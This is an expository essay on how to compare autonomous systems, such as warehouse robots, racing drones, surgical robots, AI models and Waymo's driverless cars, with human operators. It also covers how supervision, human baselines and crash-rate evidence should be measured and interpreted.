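# Measuring whether an autonomous system performs better than its human operator, and how much supervision it still needs

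## The human alone, the machine alone, and the two together

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling each step. Driverless cars are the best-known kind, but others weld car bodies, read medical scans, pick goods in warehouses or write software. People who build, buy or regulate such systems usually want to know whether the system does the job better than the person who did it before, and how much human help it still needs. They judge performance by comparing results, such as crashes per million kilometres or errors per thousand scans. To find out how much help the system needs, they measure human work, either as the hours someone spends watching or as the number of times someone steps in.

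Human, machine and joint performance are easy to confuse because a person is so often present while the system works, and any recorded result then reflects both. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) even claims that autonomy always comes with supervision in real applications. *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002) criticized the opposite habit of testing the machine and its human supervisor separately when their combined performance was what mattered. It proposed judging the two as one system. That is sensible, but a joint score doesn't show how much of the result the machine could achieve without the person.

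### Who does what

The operator is the person who does the task, or would do it, without the autonomous system: in a warehouse that buys a picking robot, the picker who used to take items off the shelves by hand. The supervisor is the person who watches, approves, helps or corrects the system while it works, such as the test driver behind the wheel of an experimental driverless car. One person may hold both roles in turn. The reason, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), is that judging a machine's output takes expertise, so the job typically goes to people who know the task, or else to specialists with training in spotting AI failures. (Roboticists often use "operator" differently. For Scholtz it means someone who adjusts the robot's control settings or takes over and steers it remotely, which makes that operator a kind of supervisor.)

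Supervision is the work that the supervisor does during operation, measured in hours or in events. A clerk who spends two hours a day approving refunds that a program proposes does two hours of supervision a day. A person can have the role of supervisor without doing the work. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, assigns roles by the design of the system and not by how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a supervisor who dozes off is still the supervisor but does no supervision. A log that shows very little supervision may therefore come from a system that needed little or from one that needed much more than it got.

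Oversight is people's power and ability to review, correct or stop a system, whether or not they use it. A hospital that can switch off its scan-reading program at any time has oversight of it, even if nobody does so for a month. Many writers use the word more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, which includes much of what is called supervision above. Its radiology example still helps distinguish the people doing the task from those overseeing it. The radiologist who reads the scan with the AI tool is part of the task, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy work in a layer above it. The paper also notes that being able to intervene requires both recognising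 when to act and having the control to do so.

An intervention is a human act during the task that changes what the system does, as when a test driver brakes for a pedestrian. An intervention is needed if the task would fail without it. Braking for a plastic bag that the car would have passed over harmlessly is an unneeded intervention, but the log may well show the same entry for both.

Operating conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, weather, speeds and tasks they design a system for. ISO/SAE's examples include a marked-off area of a city centre and dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway. Any claim about the system's performance or supervision holds only within these conditions. A car that drives well in a city centre for weeks without anyone stepping in may fail on a farm track.

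### Three performances, and a quantity that is not a performance

A sentence like "the AI beats humans" might refer to any of three different results: that of the human alone, meaning the operator without the system; that of the machine alone, with no human help during the task; or that of the supervised system, meaning the machine together with its supervisor. The supervised system's results belong to both the machine and the supervisor.

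*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that compares people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Participants classified items after seeing an AI prediction and, in some cases, a note on how accurate the AI was on items of that type. The experimenters kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

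In both tasks, people with AI were more accurate than people without it, by 14 percentage points for the reviews and 9 for the birds. For the reviews, though, the AI was more accurate alone, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to remove the people. For the birds, removing the people would have lowered accuracy by 17 points and left a machine less accurate than the unaided human. Because the human-alone and supervised figures show a gain in both cases, the machine-alone figure, which is the one most often missing, is needed to tell them apart.

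In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report an automated review of experiments with generative AI that had collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers by October 2026. Only 171 of those effects, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The review includes only papers that reported both the human alone and the human with AI, so it cannot show how common combined figures are in the wider literature, and it leaves out the many computer-science papers that test a model without people. It does show that researchers who ran controlled comparisons of people with and without AI mostly did not measure the AI alone.

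Outside the laboratory, most published operating figures describe supervised systems because nobody wants to remove the supervisor from a machine that might hurt someone or wreck the stock. The road tests have a driver on board, and a doctor reads after the hospital program. The figures therefore measure the machine and its supervisor together, and they can be excellent without showing whether the machine was responsible.

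The amount of supervision is a fourth quantity, and it is an input rather than a measure of performance. Two supervised systems can have identical error rates even if one takes up a person's whole day and the other takes ten minutes. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz argue in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that attention given to the robot is not available for the person's own tasks, so help that makes the robot more capable can make the human less capable. Whether the supervision is worthwhile depends on what the human and the robot would have achieved separately.

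### The picking robot and the former picker

To keep these quantities apart, suppose a warehouse buys a robot arm that picks items from bins and puts them in boxes for dispatch. A woman who used to do the picking now stands beside it and watches. In an eight-hour shift the robot makes 1,000 picks. A pick counts as a failure if, without a person stepping in, the box ends up with the wrong item, a damaged item or nothing.

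Three shares describe how the pair performs:

- *p* is the share of tasks that the machine alone would fail. Here the robot would fail 50 picks of the 1,000, so *p* = 0.05.
- *d* is the share of those failures that the supervisor catches and corrects. She puts right 40 of the 50, so *d* = 0.8, and 10 bad boxes leave the building.
- *f* is the share of good runs that the supervisor wrongly spoils or interrupts. Of the 950 good picks she spoils 19, by taking out a correct item that she believes to be the wrong one, so *f* = 0.02.

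Gaube and colleagues note that overseers miss wrong outputs and that oversight can also introduce new errors. People tend to forget the second problem, which *f* measures, because they think of a supervisor as a safety net that can miss failures but not cause them. A good supervisor has a high *d* and a low *f*, but improving one can worsen the other, since someone who grows more suspicious will probably catch more failures and spoil more good picks.

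Together the three shares determine how often the pair makes an error. In this shift the pair got 29 boxes wrong, the 10 that she missed and the 19 that she spoiled. Suppose she got 40 in 1,000 wrong when she did the picking herself. Then the error rates are 4.0% for the human alone, 5.0% for the machine alone and 2.9% for the supervised system. The warehouse can correctly say that errors have gone down since the robot came. But if it wrongly concludes that the robot is more accurate than the picker and moves her to another job, errors will rise to 5.0%, above the 4.0% she made alone.

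She supervises for eight hours and makes 59 interventions, of which 40 are needed and 19 are not. If each takes half a minute, she spends just under half an hour intervening and the other seven and a half hours watching. The number of interventions therefore understates her work, which takes the full eight hours. If she used to pick 1,000 items in the same eight hours, the warehouse has gained a modest improvement in accuracy but saved no labour.

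A real system is messier, first because failure can be defined in more than one way. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, report on an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelves. In 100,000 attempts it succeeded 85.86% of the time. In 9.31% it could not stow the item but kept hold of it, so the item could go back in the queue. In the remaining 4.83% something went wrong that a person ought to fix, most often an item on the floor. So *p* is about 14% if every attempt that does not stow the item is a failure, and about 5% if only those that call for a person are. Both definitions are defensible, but the smaller figure is more relevant to supervision because, as the Amazon team points out, an unproductive attempt only wastes time. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a picking robot.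 An undamaged item still in its tote is easy to retry, whereas a dropped one may need a person to fetch it, and picking up several at once causes errors later in the process.

Describing a machine as working "alone" can also be misleading. During March 2025 the Amazon robots stowed 224 items an hour, against 243 for people working on the same floor. But a person took each item out of its tote, checked it for damage, rejected kinds the robot cannot handle, such as liquids, and placed it on the conveyor. Each person fed three robot stations. This work is human help during operation, even though it doesn't correct the robot, and a fair account of the robots' rate would mention it.

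### Why neither answer gives the other

A machine that outperforms people may still need their supervision. Goodrich and colleagues formally separate a robot's capability from its freedom from reliance on others. They measure capability as the size of the set of courses of events in which the robot reaches its goal. They measure freedom from reliance as a ratio called fulfillment, which is the size of that successful set divided by the size of the set of everything the robot might do in its environment. Given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, a thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room from getting too warm scores a perfect 1 because it never needs help, even though it can do almost nothing. A far more capable robot can have a lower ratio because it also has many ways to fail.

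Capability in that sense does not yet involve a comparison with a human operator, but the same separation holds when we make that comparison. There are ordinary examples of each combination.

| | Needs little supervision | Needs much supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than the operator** | A factory robot that repeats one weld on a fixed line | An airliner's autopilot, which holds altitude more steadily than a pilot flying by hand, while the pilots stay on watch |
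| **Worse than the operator** | A robot vacuum cleaner, which misses corners that a person would reach but runs while the house is empty | A shelf-stocking robot that a person steers from a distance |

The factory robot example is based on Li's judgement that robots generally outdo people in cost, efficiency and reliability on repetitive tasks in fixed, simple surroundings. Li presents this as common knowledge, not as a measurement. The stocking robot example comes from *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), which tested a supermarket robot. On the paper's performance measure, human workers scored 2.18 (a figure from earlier literature), the robot working autonomously scored 0.75, and the robot under remote control by a trained person scored 0.24. The robot therefore performed worse than human workers in both modes, and it did worse under remote control, which took more human attention, than it did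 autonomously.

The autopilot differs from the vacuum cleaner mostly in how much harm a failure does. The comparison with the operator is usually an average over many tasks, and a good average can hide a handful of failures that somebody must be there to catch. An autopilot disengages when, say, bad weather keeps it from holding its path, and a pilot then has to fly the aircraft. The vacuum cleaner fails all the time by leaving dirt behind, but the dirt can wait until tomorrow. In the terms of the picking robot, a system with a small *p* still needs a supervisor if each failure is ruinous, and one with a large *p* may not need one if its failures do little harm.

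Four filled cells show only that neither property guarantees the other. The two may still be correlated, and there is a good intuitive case that they are. Scholtz compares the supervisor of a robot vehicle to a driving coach, who can pay less attention as the student improves. If robots are like students in this respect, a drop in supervision would be a sign of improving skill. But a coach may also pay less attention because they are bored or have more students to watch.

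Anyone who reads that a machine "outperforms humans" or "runs autonomously" therefore needs to ask whom it was compared with, in what sense it is autonomous if people still watch it and step in, and whether less supervision is the right goal.

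## Which human and which task the machine is compared with

The picking robot, working alone, got 50 boxes in 1,000 wrong. The woman who used to do the job got 40 wrong, so the robot is worse than she was. But she may have been unusually good. If the pickers on that floor average 60 wrong boxes in 1,000 and the best of them gets only 20 wrong, the vendor can truthfully say that the robot outperforms human pickers, and a competitor can truthfully say that it falls well short of an expert.

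Which figure to use depends on the decision. A manager considering moving one picker to another job needs that picker's figure. A manager who wants to replace all the pickers needs their average, weighted by how many items each one picks. The best picker's figure matters mainly for claims about what machines can do, because a robot that outperforms her also outperforms all the other pickers.

A person's error rate also varies from hour to hour. The woman's 40 errors are an average over mornings when she was fresh and the last hours of night shifts, so a robot that makes 50 could still be the better choice for nights.

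### A driver who never looks away

This variation can be deadly on the road. Comparisons of crash rates usually set the machine against the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has also used a stricter benchmark that it calls NIEON, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody brakes or swerves. Engineers simulate the conflict, have the model respond as an attentive person would, and record whether it avoids the crash. Then they put the driving software into the same situation.

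An example with invented numbers shows why this standard is harder to meet. Suppose attentive drivers have one crash per million kilometres, and that people drive impaired or distracted for 5% of the distance and crash ten times as often when they do. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million kilometres. A machine that has 1.2 crashes over the same distance has 17% fewer than the average driver and 20% more than the attentive one. It would make someone who would otherwise have driven drunk much safer, but a sober, careful driver slightly less safe.

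The attentive driver model is an incomplete benchmark too, because the test starts only once a conflict has begun. Careful people also stay out of conflicts, for example by slowing down before a blind corner. A machine could respond better than the model in every emergency and still get into more emergencies than a careful person would.

*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) scores a robot against requirements that a manufacturer or regulator sets for the task, instead of comparing it with a human. It calculates reliability by dividing the variance the requirement allows by the robot's actual variance, and the score drops to zero if the actual variance is larger. If the requirement allows a car to stray from its line with a standard deviation of 10 cm and the actual standard deviation is 5 cm, the score is 100/25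 = 4. At 12 cm it would be 0.

This leaves the question of which human to use to whoever sets the requirement. Gyagenda and Roth give the example of a lane-keeping tolerance that could be 4% or 20% of the lane's width. A regulator would probably need to know how well people keep to their lanes before choosing between the two.

### The same items and the same measure

Suppose that half of the warehouse's items are easy to pick, such as boxes, and half are awkward, such as bags and bottles. The woman's error rate is 1% on easy items and 7% on awkward ones, or 4% overall. The robot is worse at both kinds, with error rates of 2% and 8%, or 5% overall. If the warehouse then sends the robot nine easy items out of every ten, the robot's error rate falls to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. Comparing this with the woman's 4% on the even mix would wrongly suggest that the robot is the better picker.

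Sorting of this kind is common and often sensible. For example, workers kept liquids away from Amazon's stowing robots. A fair comparison requires either giving the human and the machine the same items or comparing them separately on each kind of item.

Even when the robot and the woman pick identical items, which one performs better can depend on the measure. Suppose the warehouse speeds up the robot's arm from its current rate to 150 picks an hour, against the woman's 125, and its error rate stays at 5%. The robot is then 20% faster, but 20 of its 50 errors per 1,000 picks are items it crushes or drops, while she damaged only 5 items per 1,000.

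Choosing between them requires putting a cost on a damaged item. In an hour, the robot fills 22.5 more boxes correctly than she did (142.5 against 120), but it also damages about 2.4 more items. Leaving aside the cost of other mistakes, the robot is the better choice if a damaged item costs less than nine correct picks are worth. That might be true for tins of soup but probably isn't for perfume. The comparison would also have to include wages, the price of the arm and the supervisor's hours.

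### Swift and the champion drone pilots

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) compares Swift, an autonomous quadcopter, with about the strongest human pilots available. Swift raced against three champions, who flew their own drones by watching video from an onboard camera. One was the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, another had won an international open world cup twice, and the third had been Swiss champion three times. An outside world-class pilot designed the track, a 75-metre lap through seven square gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise.

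Swift won 15 of the 25 races: five of nine against the first champion, four of seven against the second and six of nine against the third. It also flew the fastest race, half a second quicker than the best human time. If Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would still win 15 or more of 25 races about one time in five, so the race count is stronger evidence that Swift raced at champion level than that it was better than the champions. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower.

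Earlier autonomous drones had reached expert speeds using an external motion-capture system that tracked their position almost perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues considered this unfair to the human pilots and gave Swift only onboard sensors and computing for the races, but important differences between Swift and the pilots remained.

| | Swift | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 images a second | 120 images a second |
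| Sense of acceleration | Inertial sensor on board | None, since the pilot is not in the aircraft |
| Delay between sensing and acting | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds on average |
| Knowledge of the track | A map, plus training in a simulator tuned with flight data from this track | A week of practice |
| After a crash | No training in how to recover | Can fly on if the drone still works |

The simulator Swift trained in is the main limit on what the result shows, because it reproduced sensor errors measured on one real track. The team measured those errors by comparing Swift's sensor readings with its true position, recorded by motion capture. Swift's vision system also relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail, whereas the pilots coped with such changes. The finding therefore covers one track in familiar conditions, while a pilot's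 championship title is evidence of skill on many tracks.

The choice of measure also affects this comparison. Swift's lap times were lower on average and varied less than the pilots'. But a pilot with a clear lead may slow down to avoid a crash, which raises the pilot's average lap time and makes winning more likely. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. Unlike the number of wins, average lap time therefore penalises the pilots for a sensible tactic.

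### Surgical robots and surgeons

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) compared the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) with four surgeons on artificial bowel. STAR sews two ends of bowel together through small openings in the abdomen. The surgeons did the same task by hand with keyhole instruments and also with the da Vinci, a robot whose every movement a surgeon controls from a console. In every test, a moving stage imitated breathing and the team deformed the tissue at random.

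| | Surgeons by hand | Surgeons with da Vinci | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels sewn | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Average time | 51 minutes | 32 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Average gap between stitches | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm | 3.05 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm | 0.80 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 45% | 41% | 26% |

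STAR needed the fewest corrections of the needle, which matters because each extra attempt damages tissue, but it was much slower than the surgeons using the da Vinci. Which of the two stitched more consistently depends on the measure. The da Vinci surgeons' stitch spacing varied less than STAR's in millimetres, but more relative to the average gap. Saeidi and colleagues reasonably used the relative figure, which favours STAR, because closely spaced stitches tend to vary less in absolute terms. STAR and the surgeons also had different aims, since the team programmed STAR for gaps of 3 mm but told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient. The surgeons put their stitches closer together.

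The team then operated on living pigs, four with STAR and one with a surgeon sewing by hand. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26. STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 57% for the surgeon. A week later the team tested how much pressure each join could hold, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch to preserve the tissue. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held up to that limit, while STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch.

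Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 for STAR and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on measures including freedom from leaks. But the average isn't representative of any of the four pigs, and a patient would care most about the two weak joins. The surgeon's group had only one pig, so we can't tell how often a surgeon's join would have been as weak. The pigs' wounds showed no observable difference in healing or inflammation.

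All of these figures come from a supervised system. A person chose or approved STAR's sewing plan and corrected its position when it missed a stitch. In the pigs, that person also adjusted the starting position and approved firing the needle.

It is easy to lose track of which task produced a result. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. It links STAR's operations on four pigs to more consistent stitch spacing than expert surgeons achieved, but the spacing was measured in artificial bowel.

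A newer system from the same laboratory learned by imitation. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of models that control a da Vinci robot, one choosing the next step in words and the other turning the words into movement. The robot completed the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. These were outside the animal's body and had not been used in training. The result is good, but the sample is small. A robot that fails on three gallbladders in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time.

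According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the work, the stage has 17 steps, and the robot was trained on data from about 17 hours of people operating on 34 other specimens. During the test, a person loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would. The robot therefore replaced only the surgeon, and only for this stage. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* nevertheless calls it a full operation in its title.

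ZME Science also reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, so the 100% success rate counts procedures that ended well, including those with mistakes along the way. That is a good measure for a patient, provided the mistakes did no harm. But it isn't comparable with STAR's 66% or 83%, which measure the share of stitches placed correctly at the first attempt.

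The comparison with a human was much smaller than the test behind the headline result. One expert surgeon worked on the same specimens as the robot, which was possible because the team had altered the robot's instruments to make the clipping and cutting motions without clipping or cutting anything. This design avoids the problem of unequal cases, but it can compare only time and movement, not the quality of the robot's cuts. The robot moved less and more smoothly than the surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the comparison was small and that his team had deliberately run the robot slowly. The Robot Report repeats Johns Hopkins University's claim that the results were comparable to an expert surgeon's, but a comparison with one surgeon is weak support for that.

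In the most recent surgical result, a robot replaced the surgeon's assistant, who usually holds the camera in keyhole surgery. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the robot held the camera while human surgeons removed kidneys from living pigs. A surgeon with 27 years of experience did one operation with the robot, and a surgeon with 5 years did another. For comparison, the team used a human camera assistant in a third operation, on the second pig's other kidney.

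Gao and colleagues found that the picture was steadier with the robot and that the surgeon's workload, measured by questionnaire, was lower. Using both kidneys of one animal makes the cases similar, but it gives only one operation with a human assistant and one matching operation without. A steadier picture also doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome for the patient. The robot's results also depended on the surgeon it worked with, or on the pig. The camera ran without intervention for 90.8% of the expert's operation, where the only human help was wiping the lens. In the other operation the figure was 76.6%, with four manual interventions. At one point the system misidentified a swollen bowel as connective tissue, which it closely resembled, and moved the camera when it shouldn't have.

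*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review also from August 2026, concludes that no single metric captures surgical autonomy and recommends a scorecard covering technical performance, quality of movement, safety and clinical validity. The STAR results support this, as the robot was better than the da Vinci surgeons in one row of the table and worse in the next. But a scorecard doesn't show which is better overall, so a hospital still has to decide how many extra minutes under anaesthetic it will accept for fewer needle corrections.

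### Human baselines for AI models

Developers of AI models make the same kind of comparison on written tests and call the human result the "baseline". The test-takers can be students, specialists or people who sign up online, and it is easy to forget about them when a chart shows their average as a line.

A human baseline is unstable when it comes from a small group. Suppose five biologists take a test and score 40, 50, 50, 60 and 90. Their mean is 58 and their median is 50, so a model that scores 55 is below the mean but above the median. If the fifth biologist had not taken the test, the mean would have been 50 and the model would have scored above both.

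Recruitment and effort also affect the result. A chemist from the wrong branch of chemistry counts as an expert but lacks the relevant expertise. Someone paid a flat fee for a four-hour test has little reason to check their answers in the last hour, and boredom can lower a person's score but not a program's. The conditions may also differ unintentionally, for example if the people may search the web and the model may not, or if the model's score is the best of several attempts while each person gets one. Human task times, which researchers use to rate software agents, have all these weaknesses.

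*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe the human baseline they compare a model with. A report should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. It should also give their results, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. If the developer summarises the human scores with a statistic other than the mean or the one used for the model, it should briefly justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

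These rules concern disclosure. A developer could follow all of them and still use a weak baseline, such as three tired volunteers, but readers would know there were only three and could discount the comparison.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few did not appear at all. This finding covers the whole standard, of which the human baseline is only one part, and the reports are now more than a year old.

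### The best available alternative

The unaided human is arguably the wrong baseline for all of these comparisons. Instead of buying the robot, the warehouse could give the woman a scanner that beeps when she picks up the wrong item. If that cuts her errors from 40 in 1,000 to 15, she does better than the robot and its supervisor together, who got 29 boxes wrong, and the scanner costs far less. Many breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read each scan, so a machine that outperforms one radiologist may offer them no benefit.

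The STAR experiment shows how much the result can depend on the surgeons' tools. The robot needed far fewer needle corrections than surgeons sewing by hand, and the difference in time was too small to distinguish from chance. When the same surgeons used a da Vinci, the robot still needed fewer corrections but took 23 minutes longer. This second comparison is more relevant to a hospital that already owns a da Vinci. It wasn't made in the pigs because the hospital allowed its da Vinci to be used only on human patients.

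The objection seems largely right as advice to a buyer. The buyer gives up the best alternative, and a vendor who reports only a win over the unaided human may be hiding a loss to a cheap gadget. But the best alternative differs from place to place. A hospital without a da Vinci, or without surgeons trained to use one, needs the comparison with hand sewing. The best alternative also changes from year to year, so a published win over it goes out of date faster than a win over people working by hand.

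The unaided figure is also needed to work out where an improvement comes from. In the warehouse, the woman's results with and without the scanner show that it prevents 25 errors in 1,000. The scanner would presumably catch some of the robot's errors too. Until the warehouse tries that, it has only compared a picker with a scanner to a robot without one.

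## How much evidence shows that a machine is safer: driverless cars

The picking robot makes about 50 errors in a shift, so the warehouse has a fair idea of its error rate by the end of the first day. Road deaths are far rarer, with 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. If a driverless car covers a million miles without killing anyone, that is very little evidence that it is safer, because an average human driver has a 99% chance of doing the same.

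### Miles without a death

If a car has *R* deaths per mile, its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *R*, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. When *R* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*). A tester who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R* needs a run so long that a car with rate *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

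*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*R*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to the human death rate and got 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

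Even 275 million miles is enough only if the car has no deaths over that distance. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would have 2.4 deaths on average and only a 9% chance of having none, so it would fail the test about nine times out of ten. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, and the tester then has to show that there were fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

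### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

Counts of rare events vary by chance. If the events are independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which a count that averages *x* typically strays from that average by about √*x*. To show that a car is safer, the gap between its expected deaths and people's has to be large compared with this scatter. For a human death rate λ₀ and a lower rate λ for the car, the distance is

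*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a car safer when it is only as safe as human drivers, and the 0.842 gives a safer car an 80% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with 20% fewer deaths would need more than 11 billion miles of driving to pass. Human drivers would have about 124 deaths over that distance and the car about 99, with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap of 25 is two and a half standard deviations. A car with 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion miles. The difference in death rates is a quarter of the size, which multiplies the distance by 16, and the rest of the increase comes from this car having a higher death rate than the first.

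The formula also breaks down for large improvements. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, it gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million. The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which works poorly when the expected number is below one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND's estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, on these grounds. With exact Poisson probabilities, the answer is about 580 million miles. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of two or fewer, whereas the safer car would have an 87% chance. A large fleet could drive that far in a few years.

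Both calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed. But that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than human drivers one year may not be safer than them ten years later.

Another objection is that the calculation ignores everything except mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineering mailing list, proposes asking how much the miles add to the confidence developers had before the car went on the road. Suppose that, after design checks and simulation, engineers are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think that otherwise it has the same rate as humans. A hundred million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 96%. This is more realistic than ignoring the earlier evidence, but the result is only as reliable as the initial 90% estimate, which a regulator may not share.

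### Intervals and margins

The scatter also determines the uncertainty in an observed count, *x*. An approximate 95% interval for the true average runs from *x* − 1.96√*x* to *x* + 1.96√*x*, so 100 crashes are compatible with an average between about 80 and 120. For counts below about 30, the exact Poisson interval is better.

A tester can use such an interval to support a claim of superiority or non-inferiority. Superiority means that the machine is better than people, and it requires the whole interval to lie below the human rate. Non-inferiority means that the machine is not worse by more than a margin the tester fixes in advance, so the interval only has to lie below the human rate plus that margin. Kalra and Paddock point out that showing non-inferiority could take fewer miles. With a margin of 20% and a car that is really 20% safer, the gap to detect doubles, and the distance required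 falls from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion. However, a car could then pass even if it killed six people where human drivers would have killed five.

Counting events more common than deaths reduces the miles needed much more. By the same calculation, detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions, but not in severe ones.

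### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough without a person at the wheel to compare injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analysed 56.7 million such miles in a peer-reviewed study. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and matched it to Waymo's driving in three respects:

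- **Vehicle:** only passenger vehicles count.
- **Road:** only the types of road that Waymo used count, which excludes freeways.
- **Place:** the human data come from the areas where Waymo operates, weighted by how many miles Waymo drives in each part of them.

Driverless cars need to be compared with human drivers in the same place, because crash rates vary widely between cities. On Waymo's current figures, the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be 55% below the San Francisco benchmark and 54% above the Phoenix one.

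Crashes also have to be counted the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. Crashes in police data involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so dividing that count by the fleet's mileage gives a crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing that rate with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

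An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The larger study divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of federal crash reports, found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The comparison, which Waymo updates on its website, now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

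| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes, against number expected of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 against 1,024 |

The reduction is largest for the most severe outcome, but the evidence for it is the weakest. An exact Poisson interval for three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be too low, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only if it has obtained a police report that grades the injury as serious or fatal. If Waymo obtained three more such reports, the reduction would still be 90%.

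The table has no separate row for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference, and the zero-failure rule shows why. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

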